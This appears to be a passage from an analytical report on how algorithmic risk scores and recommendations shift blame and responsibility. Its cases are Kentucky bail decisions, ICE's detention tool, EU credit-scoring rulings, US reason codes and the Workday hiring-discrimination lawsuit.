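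The questions measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. In a study of self-driving cars described in MIT Sloan Management Review, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control. Overall, respondents said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to step in when something went wrong. A loan officer could likewise accept responsibility in a survey and still approve whatever the software recommends.

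People who hope that AI advice will excuse them may also be disappointed. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked observers to divide responsibility between a decision maker and an adviser. When the decision maker followed selfish advice, observers gave a human adviser an average responsibility score of 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. This difference was very small compared with the variation between observers, which had a standard deviation of more than 25 points. Observers also punished the decision maker no less for following a human adviser than for following an AI. On this evidence, a manager who wants an adviser for protection has no reason to prefer an AI, and perhaps a very slight reason to prefer a human.

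### From a click to a purchase

The experiments used online participants, whose choices may differ from those of procurement officers. A company buying software may have lawyers, competing bids and a committee that asks why one product costs more than another. These make it harder to choose ignorance openly, but they also give the officer more people to fear. The small stakes in the experiments could also mislead in either direction. Full cheating in the die-roll task earned an average of only 25 cents more than honesty, which may be too little to tempt some people and so little that others consider cheating harmless. A manager whose annual bonus depends on loan repayments has more to gain, but also more to lose if the lender is caught discriminating.

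In Köbis's experiments, the person who set the dial also collected the money. In a company, an executive usually chooses the software and the pay scheme, and other people work with them. An executive could buy a system with full explanations, tie loan officers' bonuses to repayment, and end up with explanations that many officers never open. This could happen without her avoiding any information herself or intending the result. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a product affects the people who use it than of why an executive chose it.

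To study the executive's motive, researchers could offer purchasing managers two systems with the same price and accuracy, only one of which recorded who set the cut-off and why. They could tell some managers that their superiors would investigate any harmful decision and others that nobody would. The prospect of an investigation should make the system without records more attractive if managers want missing records to shield them from blame, but less attractive if they expect superiors to punish missing records, as Chan's observers punished people who had looked away.

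## Court and detention records: what happens when a tool's recommendation changes

Participants in the experiments risked only small sums. Judges who set bail can lose a job or an election over a bad choice, and immigration officers who decide whether to detain people answer to superiors who may punish them for a release that goes wrong. Governments keep records of these decisions and sometimes change the software that officials use to make them for political reasons. If a change takes effect on a known date, or applies to some people and not others, a researcher can compare what officials did with and without a particular recommendation. Kentucky's courts made such a change in 2011, and the US immigration service made one in 2017.

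### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to be released. Starting in March 2011, the officer calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, having another case already pending added 7 points, and having no settled local address added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. Officers told judges the risk level but not the score.

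In June 2011 a state law meant to reduce the jail population added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. The recommendation would have matched existing practice if it had covered only scores below 4 instead of all scores below 14.

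Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In her model, a judge's only costs are to reputation. Money bail costs the judge something if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. Release without money bail costs the judge something if the defendant commits a crime or misses court. The judge requires money when

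chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of defendants given money bail stay in jail, and that a judge loses 1 unit of reputation for each detention and 5 for each case of misconduct after a lenient decision. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%.

If a recommendation only conveys the risk level, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the level from the officer. If it also shields the judge from blame, a defendant's misconduct harms the judge less. For example, if that harm falls from 5 units to 2.5, the cut-off rises to 20%, and a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct is released without paying. If recommendations do shield judges, then, we should see more leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no change for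 high-risk ones.

The records fit the second prediction. Albright, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, told McKay (2025) in the bank's article *Who decides?* that lawmakers might now share the blame when a lenient decision went wrong. McKay notes that a judge's harsh mistakes stay hidden. Judges therefore had more to gain from sharing the blame for lenient decisions than for harsh ones.

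### How large the effect was

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, although her main results table lists 142,466. She excluded offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the resulting change in which defendants reached a judge could have been mistaken for a change in judges' behaviour.

Her simpler method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. If something else had made Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer, it should have helped both groups. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%.

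The other method compares defendants just below and just above the boundary. Someone with 13 points got the recommendation and someone with 14 did not, though they were almost equally risky. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below the boundary without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the officer described those defendants as "moderate" instead of "high" risk, so it grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges released only 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so the recommendation made such releases about 40% more likely at the boundary.

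Some of the added leniency might have come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time, because officers and judges could leave it out of their conversation before the law but had to discuss it afterwards. To estimate how often judges had ignored the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. She calculated that the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

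The correction is smaller than it looks, because the original 50% is an average for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the final 30% to 40% applies to defendants near the upper boundary. The final range is also less certain than it appears, because it accounts for what judges knew but not for chance variation in the estimates. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March.

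Another check supports her conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, so judges hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Whether the judges wanted cover

Albright infers from the pattern of decisions that recommendations give judges cover from blame. Her records don't measure blame or show what judges and officers said to each other on the phone. She offers supporting anecdotes, including reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The head of a Milwaukee prosecutor's office also faced calls for removal after a defendant received a low bail that did not fit the risk assessment.

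Kentucky's judges may have deferred to the legislature. A statute has an authority that a vendor's software lacks, and a judge may follow a statute out of duty even if no one would blame her for ignoring it. Judges might also have concluded from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. Albright assumes that judges already had all the information the recommendation could convey, but "moderate" is vague. A new view of moderate risk would not easily explain the change for defendants with no risk factors.

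The model allows another explanation. A judge's choice depends on the cost of misconduct relative to the cost of detention, so raising the cost of detention has the same effect as lowering the cost of misconduct. In the invented example, doubling the cost of detention from 1 to 2 also moves the cut-off from 10% to 20%. Judges may have felt more exposed to blame when they required money bail against the legislature's advice, rather than safer about releasing people. Bail records cannot distinguish these two changes. Comparing judges who were about to face an election with judges who had just won one might help, since protection from blame should matter more to those about to face one.

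Some evidence suggests that judges respond to the threat of blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which Albright cites, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest provided no information about the people then before the judge, but it may have reminded her how newspapers react when a released defendant commits a crime.

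The same researchers found that judges, including Kentucky's, often override algorithms. Even after the law, Kentucky's judges demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases where the algorithm recommended against it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) cites a court system in which judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. It also cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion, an alternative to prison, and 27% of recommendations against it. A recommendation can evidently change many decisions even if judges override it in many others.

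Judges may also cite a score to protect themselves from criticism without letting it change their decisions. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about risk assessments and found that they used scores selectively to justify decisions. A judge who has already decided to detain someone can mention a high score and leave out a low one. Interviews depend on judges being candid and knowing what influenced them, but selective use is a good reason to distrust simple counts of how often judges agree with a tool. Albright's estimates are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure how decisions changed when the recommendation changed.

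### An agency that edits its tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. The tool rates a person's danger to the public and flight risk as low, medium or high. It originally combined these ratings into one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. An officer could disagree with the result, and a supervisor made the final decision.

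Outsiders knew little about the scoring until Evans and Koulish published the rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). They and their colleagues had filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued after the government replied that it had no relevant records. Evans and Koulish are not neutral, since Evans directs a legal clinic for immigrants and the article calls for an end to the detention system. But the article's account of how the tool changed rests mostly on ICE's own memos, training guides and scoring tables.

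In early 2013 the tool recommended release for 0.8% of people and detention without bond for 47%. Supervisors released 10% and detained 76% without bond, and they overrode the tool in 25% of cases. Drunk driving charges were a common reason, and some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a charge, whatever the tool recommended.

In January 2014 ICE revised the scoring to bring it closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" its staff were making, rather than telling those offices to follow the tool. ICE predicted in its memo that supervisors would need to override the tool less often. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that anyone had adjusted the scores based on whether people rated as low risk went on to commit crimes or miss hearings.

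The revision raised the severity of most drug possession offences and lowered the highest score that counted as low danger from 4 points to 3, so two traffic offences in the past five years, worth 2 points each, were now enough to classify someone as a medium danger. Other changes were more lenient. The tool began to recommend release for people who posed a low danger and a medium flight risk, and it treated petty theft less severely.

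Some of the revisions also changed what supervisors had to write down. Supervisors had to explain overriding the tool, but not a decision they made after a "supervisor to determine" result. When ICE moved people from low to medium danger, the tool often no longer recommended release, so a supervisor could detain them as before without giving a written reason.

In February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool again to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight risk score, and 9 points counted as high. Most of the older signs of flight risk, such as having previously avoided removal, no longer counted. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a companion report on New York, says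 that ICE's office there set a bond for 559 people in 2014 and for one person in 2016.

The scoring of drunk driving suggests that ICE knew some of its "risk" points did not measure danger. A drunk driving charge, even without a conviction, added 7 points to the score used to recommend detention, as many as intentional homicide. But the tool used the offence's ordinary rating of low or moderate severity to set the security level of a detainee's facility. If ICE had thought the 7 points measured danger, it would presumably have used them for both decisions.

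ICE kept the tool's results from detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed detention. This secrecy hid mistakes as well as policy choices. Evans and Koulish found that the tool treated removal charges for violating a protection order as requiring detention, although Congress had not made detention mandatory for those charges. Nobody outside ICE could have noticed the error from an individual case.

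### The tool stops recommending release

In early 2017 the Trump administration told officers to enforce immigration law against everyone, regardless of risk. Koulish and Evans report that New York supervisors then overrode the tool's recommendations more often for people who posed a low danger, with the rate rising from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. On 5 June ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, which let supervisors detain these people without overriding it, and the override rate quickly fell.

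ICE also cut by two-thirds the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors, so the tool recommended detention more than nine times out of ten. Hausman compared decisions across the country just before and just after the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Because he looked for a sudden break on one date, a gradual tightening of policy earlier in the year should not explain the drop, but another order that took effect at the same time could.

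Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after the change, even though it now recommended detaining many people it would previously have recommended releasing or referring. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

The loss of cover could explain this. Until June 2017, when the tool stopped recommending release, an officer who released someone could sometimes point to its recommendation. But officers had rejected release recommendations well over half the time, so this cover can't have mattered much to most of them. They had almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Obedience explains the change at least as well, because ICE officers answer to their supervisors and lack a judge's independence. Hausman also could not separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changes ICE made to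 the flight-risk scores at the same time, so his study is weaker evidence than Albright's about recommendations alone.

The ICE case is much stronger evidence that an organisation can change policy through software. Immigration law requires an individual decision for people whose detention isn't mandatory, so an open order to detain all of them would have been easier to challenge in court. With the revised tool, officers still interviewed each person and calculated a score, but even the lowest score could no longer produce a recommendation to release. The available documents don't show whether ICE chose this method for legal protection or just because editing the software was quicker than retraining thousands of officers.

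In public, ICE continued to place responsibility on its officers. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, a spokesman acknowledged that the tool could no longer recommend release, but said that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". SafeRent made the same kind of argument about landlords. The spokesman also said that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) concluded from ICE's data that the tool had lost that ability in about February 2015.

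It was also unclear who within ICE was responsible for the tool. The office that oversaw its use closed in January 2017, and ICE never gave the job to another office, according to HSToday's account of a later federal audit. The auditors found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3%. In 190 of the 266 releases they sampled, staff had not adequately explained why they departed from the recommendation.

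In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the government's inspector general recommended a formal policy on documenting decisions, especially those that deviate from the tool. Better records would make releases easier to trace. But if officers must justify a release at length and can justify detention simply by citing the software, the policy will also discourage them from using their own judgement, much as the penalty does in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

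### Who sets the recommendation

Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and its recommendation made judges more lenient. Officers at ICE became harsher because of a tool revised under managers who wanted more people in detention. If both results occurred partly because following a recommendation protects people from blame, that protection can encourage either leniency or harshness, and whoever writes the recommendation can choose which.

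The two cases differ more in how openly the officials in charge acted. Kentucky's lawmakers set the line in a public statute, so a judge who relied on it could name who had told her to be lenient. Cover can therefore work when everyone knows who decided, as fairness opinions also suggest, and it may even work better when the authority behind the recommendation is well known. ICE's secrecy helped the agency more than it helped an officer defending a decision to a supervisor. The supervisor could see the tool's results, but for years the agency did not have to defend its scoring to judges or the public.

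Neither the judges nor the officers had chosen their software, so their behaviour does not show that anyone would pay for protection from blame. ICE's managers are closer to buyers, and they also controlled the tool's design. They judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, and *The Human Factor*, a study by Koulish and Calvo, connects the changes to the tool with the preferences of the officers who used it. Supervisors overrode advice to release more than advice to detain, so a team trying to reduce disagreement had reason to make the tool harsher, whether or not anybody wanted protection from blame. A commercial vendor that measures success by how often customers accept its recommendations would have the same incentive.

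## Case records in lending and hiring

Private lenders and employers don't publish the kind of records that allowed Albright and Hausman to compare decisions before and after a software change. Outsiders learn how a commercial scoring product works mostly through lawsuits, where the parties have to describe the product and say who they think made the decision. A judge can then compare their answers with what they told customers.

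Court files are a poor guide to how common a practice is, because few people who are refused a loan or a job sue. They also contain little evidence of why anyone bought the software. In three of the best-documented cases, the buyer was not a party. A German borrower challenged the credit bureau that scored her rather than the lender that refused her. An Austrian customer pursued a credit assessment company rather than the phone operator that had relied on it. An American who had been turned down by employers more than 100 times sued their software vendor but none of the employers. The simpler explanation is that the vendor held the information the claimants wanted, or was the one company involved in all the refusals, though the software may have drawn attention away from its buyers.

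### How a score becomes a refusal

A credit bureau collects records of people's debts and payments, mostly from lenders. When someone applies for a loan, the lender sends the applicant's details to the bureau and gets back a score. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and usually also considers the applicant's income and other information it has. The bureau controls the scoring formula and the lender normally controls the cut-off, much as SafeRent and Metropolitan divided control over Mary Louis's application.

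SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave alike. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its methods, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

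The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Whoever makes such a decision must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Wiesbaden judges noticed that this duty might fall on nobody, because the lender made the decision without having the information, and SCHUFA, which had it, said it made no decision. Both companies could benefit from this gap even if neither had planned it.

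In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As the National Law Review explains, this rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from the independent choices of the companies using its scores. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the Court of Justice sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether an exemption in German law allowed SCHUFA's scoring, without ruling that the scoring was illegal.

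The test makes a bureau's duties depend on what its customers do. If one lender refuses everybody below a cut-off and another considers the score alongside payslips and a conversation with the applicant, the same SCHUFA score may be a decision in the first case and only a piece of information in the second. The applicant would need the lender's records to find out which. Bureaus now have a reason to want lenders to exercise judgement when they review each file, but a nominal human review might also satisfy them.

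### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on how much the company behind a score must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court to protect what it called a trade secret.

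It lost in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court held that this did not let her understand how it had reached her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it considered that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert listed:

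- the personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to hand over scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data (quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog). The company need not disclose the algorithm (Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*), but the explanation must be good enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision (the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). A company can no longer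 withhold information just by declaring it a trade secret. It must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

Explaining the formula behind a credit score may not be enough to explain a refusal. CK's score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). If so, she was probably refused because of a high cut-off or some rule applied alongside the score, and even a perfect explanation of how the company had calculated the score would not have told her which.

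The case also shows that a right to an explanation may pose little threat to a buyer. After first winning in court, CK kept going for more than five years over a contract worth €120 a year. Hardly anyone else would do that, so a company can expect to explain very few of its refusals, even though the law entitles every refused customer to ask.

### Reasons that come with the score

American lenders have an older and more routine duty to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is the kind of answer Metropolitan gave Mary Louis. If the lender relies on a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the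 system scored, and the official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A lender that buys its scores cannot obey this rule unless the vendor also supplies reasons. Scoring companies therefore designed their systems to return a few reason codes with each score. Each code stands for a factor, such as a short credit history, and the lender turns the codes into a letter.

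This is good evidence that vendors design products around their customers' legal exposure, which is one step in the argument about demand for cover. But here that exposure led them to provide more explanation. Many participants in Chan's loan experiment skipped the explanation when they could, but a lender needs reason codes whether or not its staff want to read them.

A reason code can comply with the law and still be a doubtful account of why an applicant was rejected. The commentary to Regulation B allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs 180 points and gets 135.

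| Factor (invented figures) | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Use of available credit | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 135 | 185 | 220 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant's biggest shortfalls are in her use of available credit (20 points) and the length of her credit history (15). Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfalls are in her payment history (35) and her use of available credit (25). A lender whose letter gives two reasons may therefore list her payment history first or omit it, depending on which comparison it uses. Neither letter would be false, but each would lead her to fix different things.

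This system adds up points, so anyone with the scorecard can check the codes. In a complex machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so separate software has to estimate afterwards how much each factor contributed. Different methods can rank the factors differently. The applicant sees only the code and cannot tell whether another method would have produced a different one.

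The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse missing or vague reasons by saying that a model was too complicated to understand. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations are approximations, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the real reason. The circulars are the plainest official statement that complexity is no excuse, but they only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without asking Congress. The duty to give reasons would remain, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

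### Software that grades job applicants

US employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they were rejected, so vendors of hiring software have had less reason to develop anything like reason codes. The most detailed public record of how such software works comes from a lawsuit against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's human resources products.

The lawsuit concerns several Workday features that an employer can turn on or off. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes one called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acquired two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight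 measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people who might suit a new one.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and alleges that every application failed. He says one job matched the work he was already doing as a contractor for the company that was hiring. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it.

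In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of Mobley's discrimination case against Workday proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, whether it uses people or software. To decide the motion, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he alleged nothing that suggested Workday intended to discriminate.

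At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knows its tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor was not covered either, nobody would be liable. The Wiesbaden judges had reasoned similarly about SCHUFA and its lenders. In both cases, one company had the knowledge and another had the legal duty, so each could deny responsibility by pointing to what it lacked.

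The hypothetical employer could still be liable. Whatever an employer's motive, US law also forbids many practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage one group more than others without adequate justification. Ignorance therefore protects a buyer against claims of intentional discrimination but not claims of disparate impact. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), an essay arguing that vendors should be liable, notes that an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Applicants can still bring such claims, as Mobley has, but a buyer who prefers not to know what its software does now faces less risk of federal enforcement.

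Lin's ruling doesn't help such a buyer either. She quoted the Supreme Court's view that employers cannot avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to others. If a vendor is found to be the employer's agent, the vendor may become a co-defendant, but the employer remains liable.

Chang also discusses a defense that vendors could raise under ordinary agency law, which says that an agent acts subject to the control of the person it works for. An employer cannot inspect or direct a secret algorithm, so a vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor and falls outside the statutes. If courts agreed, vendors could reduce their legal risk by keeping customers from understanding their products. Chang answers that the right to control is enough to make the vendor an agent, even if nobody uses it, and that employers keep this right because they can switch features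 off, audit the results, override a recommendation or end the contract. This seems legally right, but a buyer who wants to avoid responsibility has a reason not to use that control.

### The employer's rule or the vendor's score

In her 2024 order Lin also gave an example of software that would not make its vendor liable. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet software's maker takes no part in the decision. She applied this distinction again in May 2025, when she allowed people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim in a collective action. Members must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received this result or Workday rejected them automatically. The collective excludes applicants who failed only on criteria that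 the employer chose.

Distinguishing between rules written by the customer and rules written by the vendor makes sense, but it gives the two companies opposite interests. A vendor is safer if its customers write the rules, while a customer who wants someone to blame is better off if the vendor writes them. The distinction also requires good records, because someone who gets a rejection email at 1:50 a.m. cannot tell whether she failed an employer's licence requirement or received a "low" from the vendor's Candidate Skills Match.

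Mobley alleges that another Workday product learns which candidates an employer dislikes and then recommends fewer people like them. Workday says the product only connects employers to other companies' tools. If a system did work that way, neither the employer nor the vendor would have chosen the rule it followed. The employer would be in much the same position as the participants in Köbis's die-roll experiment who picked training data instead of writing rules.

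Chang proposes a test for software that makes recommendations but leaves the rejection to a recruiter. If recruiters almost never override the software, the vendor has in practice made the decision. This test would detect human review that exists in name only, which a test based on job descriptions would miss. However, override rates may also be low because the tool is good and recruiters agree with it, or because the vendor adjusted it to match what recruiters were already doing, as ICE did with its risk assessment. A better test would compare the decisions recruiters make with and without seeing the score. Employers could easily run that comparison, but they might not want a court to see the result.

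### Tests that the other side cannot read

Mobley's lawyers wanted to see Workday's own tests for bias. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, her reasons were that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the tests was to obtain legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected, according to HH Law, that assigning a lawyer to a data file does not turn technical work into legal advice.

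Workday publishes an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that a company cannot advertise its tests and keep them secret. Beeler disagreed, because a company does not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that tests exist. Workday can therefore tell customers and applicants that it has tested the software without telling them the results.

Testing through lawyers is more useful to a company than willful ignorance. A company that avoids testing may miss a fault it would have wanted to repair, whereas testing through lawyers lets it find the fault, decide whether to repair it, and keep the results from opponents in court. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since some companies would not test at all if every bad result became evidence against them. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies using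 AI in hiring put lawyers in charge of their bias tests to keep the results from opponents. Few applicants will ever see audit results outside places such as New York City, where employers must publish them.

The plaintiffs also failed to get the application records of Workday's customers. Workday stores the data, but its contract says that the "Customer owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", and Beeler found that Workday therefore did not control the data. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. The clause helped to leave applicants going back and forth between Workday and its customers, with each side referring them to the other. The contract's drafters may not have had a discrimination suit in mind, since employers have other good reasons to keep ownership of job applications.

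Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the workforce statistics it files with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff and the figures might show what it knew about the tools' effects.

The ruling is a warning to buyers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) says that contract terms protecting a vendor may leave the employer to produce the data instead, and advises employers to negotiate for access to scores and bias-test results before they sign. It adds that if an employer has not kept the data needed to measure disparate impact, a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer discrimination from the missing data. This resembles the missing-records rule in the simple model of a buyer's choice, which makes a traceable system the better purchase if courts apply it often enough.

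### Where the Workday case stands

The rulings in the Workday case so far decide which claims can go forward, who may join them and what evidence each side must share. Nobody has proved that Workday's software discriminates. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused in June 2026 to remove the claims under California law. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. By September the plaintiffs were asking her to certify the case as a class action (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)).

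Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November in which Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

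Workday argues in part that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Judge Lin accepts this, the number of people involved will become a defence, a practical use of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. No applicant is likely to spend years in court over one vacancy, and hardly any could afford the statistical evidence. Workday may still be describing accurately how employers use the software.

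Workday's best evidence that its software did not cause the rejections is a comparison between employers. By its count, the plaintiffs had applied to 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not, and they reported either rejection or silence from both groups. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so these reports do not show that the plaintiffs had the same success rate with both groups. Comparing the rates would require application records that Workday says it does not control.

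Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, does not depend on who made the hiring decision. Applicants filed it in California in January 2026, claiming that Eightfold, a hiring software company, broke consumer reporting laws. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* says the applicants object to having their data collected for automated "dossiers" that they could not see. Chang suggests that their lawyers relied on consumer reporting laws because Eightfold only makes recommendations, which would make it harder to present the company as the employer's agent. The applicants do not have to show that anyone discriminated. If they win, companies that score job applicants may have to let them see their files and dispute mistakes, much as credit bureaus do for borrowers.

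### What the vendors offer

Workday described its products differently to customers and to the court. On its website, it offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" and promised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". In the lawsuit, it stated that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" how well applicants would do. Lin compared the statements in her 2025 order and remarked that Workday had not explained how they were consistent. Workday appeared to argue that its software does not recommend anyone because it cannot reject people without some involvement by the employer.

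Workday's website offered customers speed and fairness. Employers could take "equitable" as a promise of compliance with discrimination law, and a skills score as a promise of accuracy in finding the best staff. Neither is an offer to take the blame. The fact sheet about bias testing comes closer, because an employer facing a complaint could cite it. But a buyer who wanted accuracy or compliance, rather than just something to cite, would also ask for the test results. The public record does not show what Workday's customers asked for.

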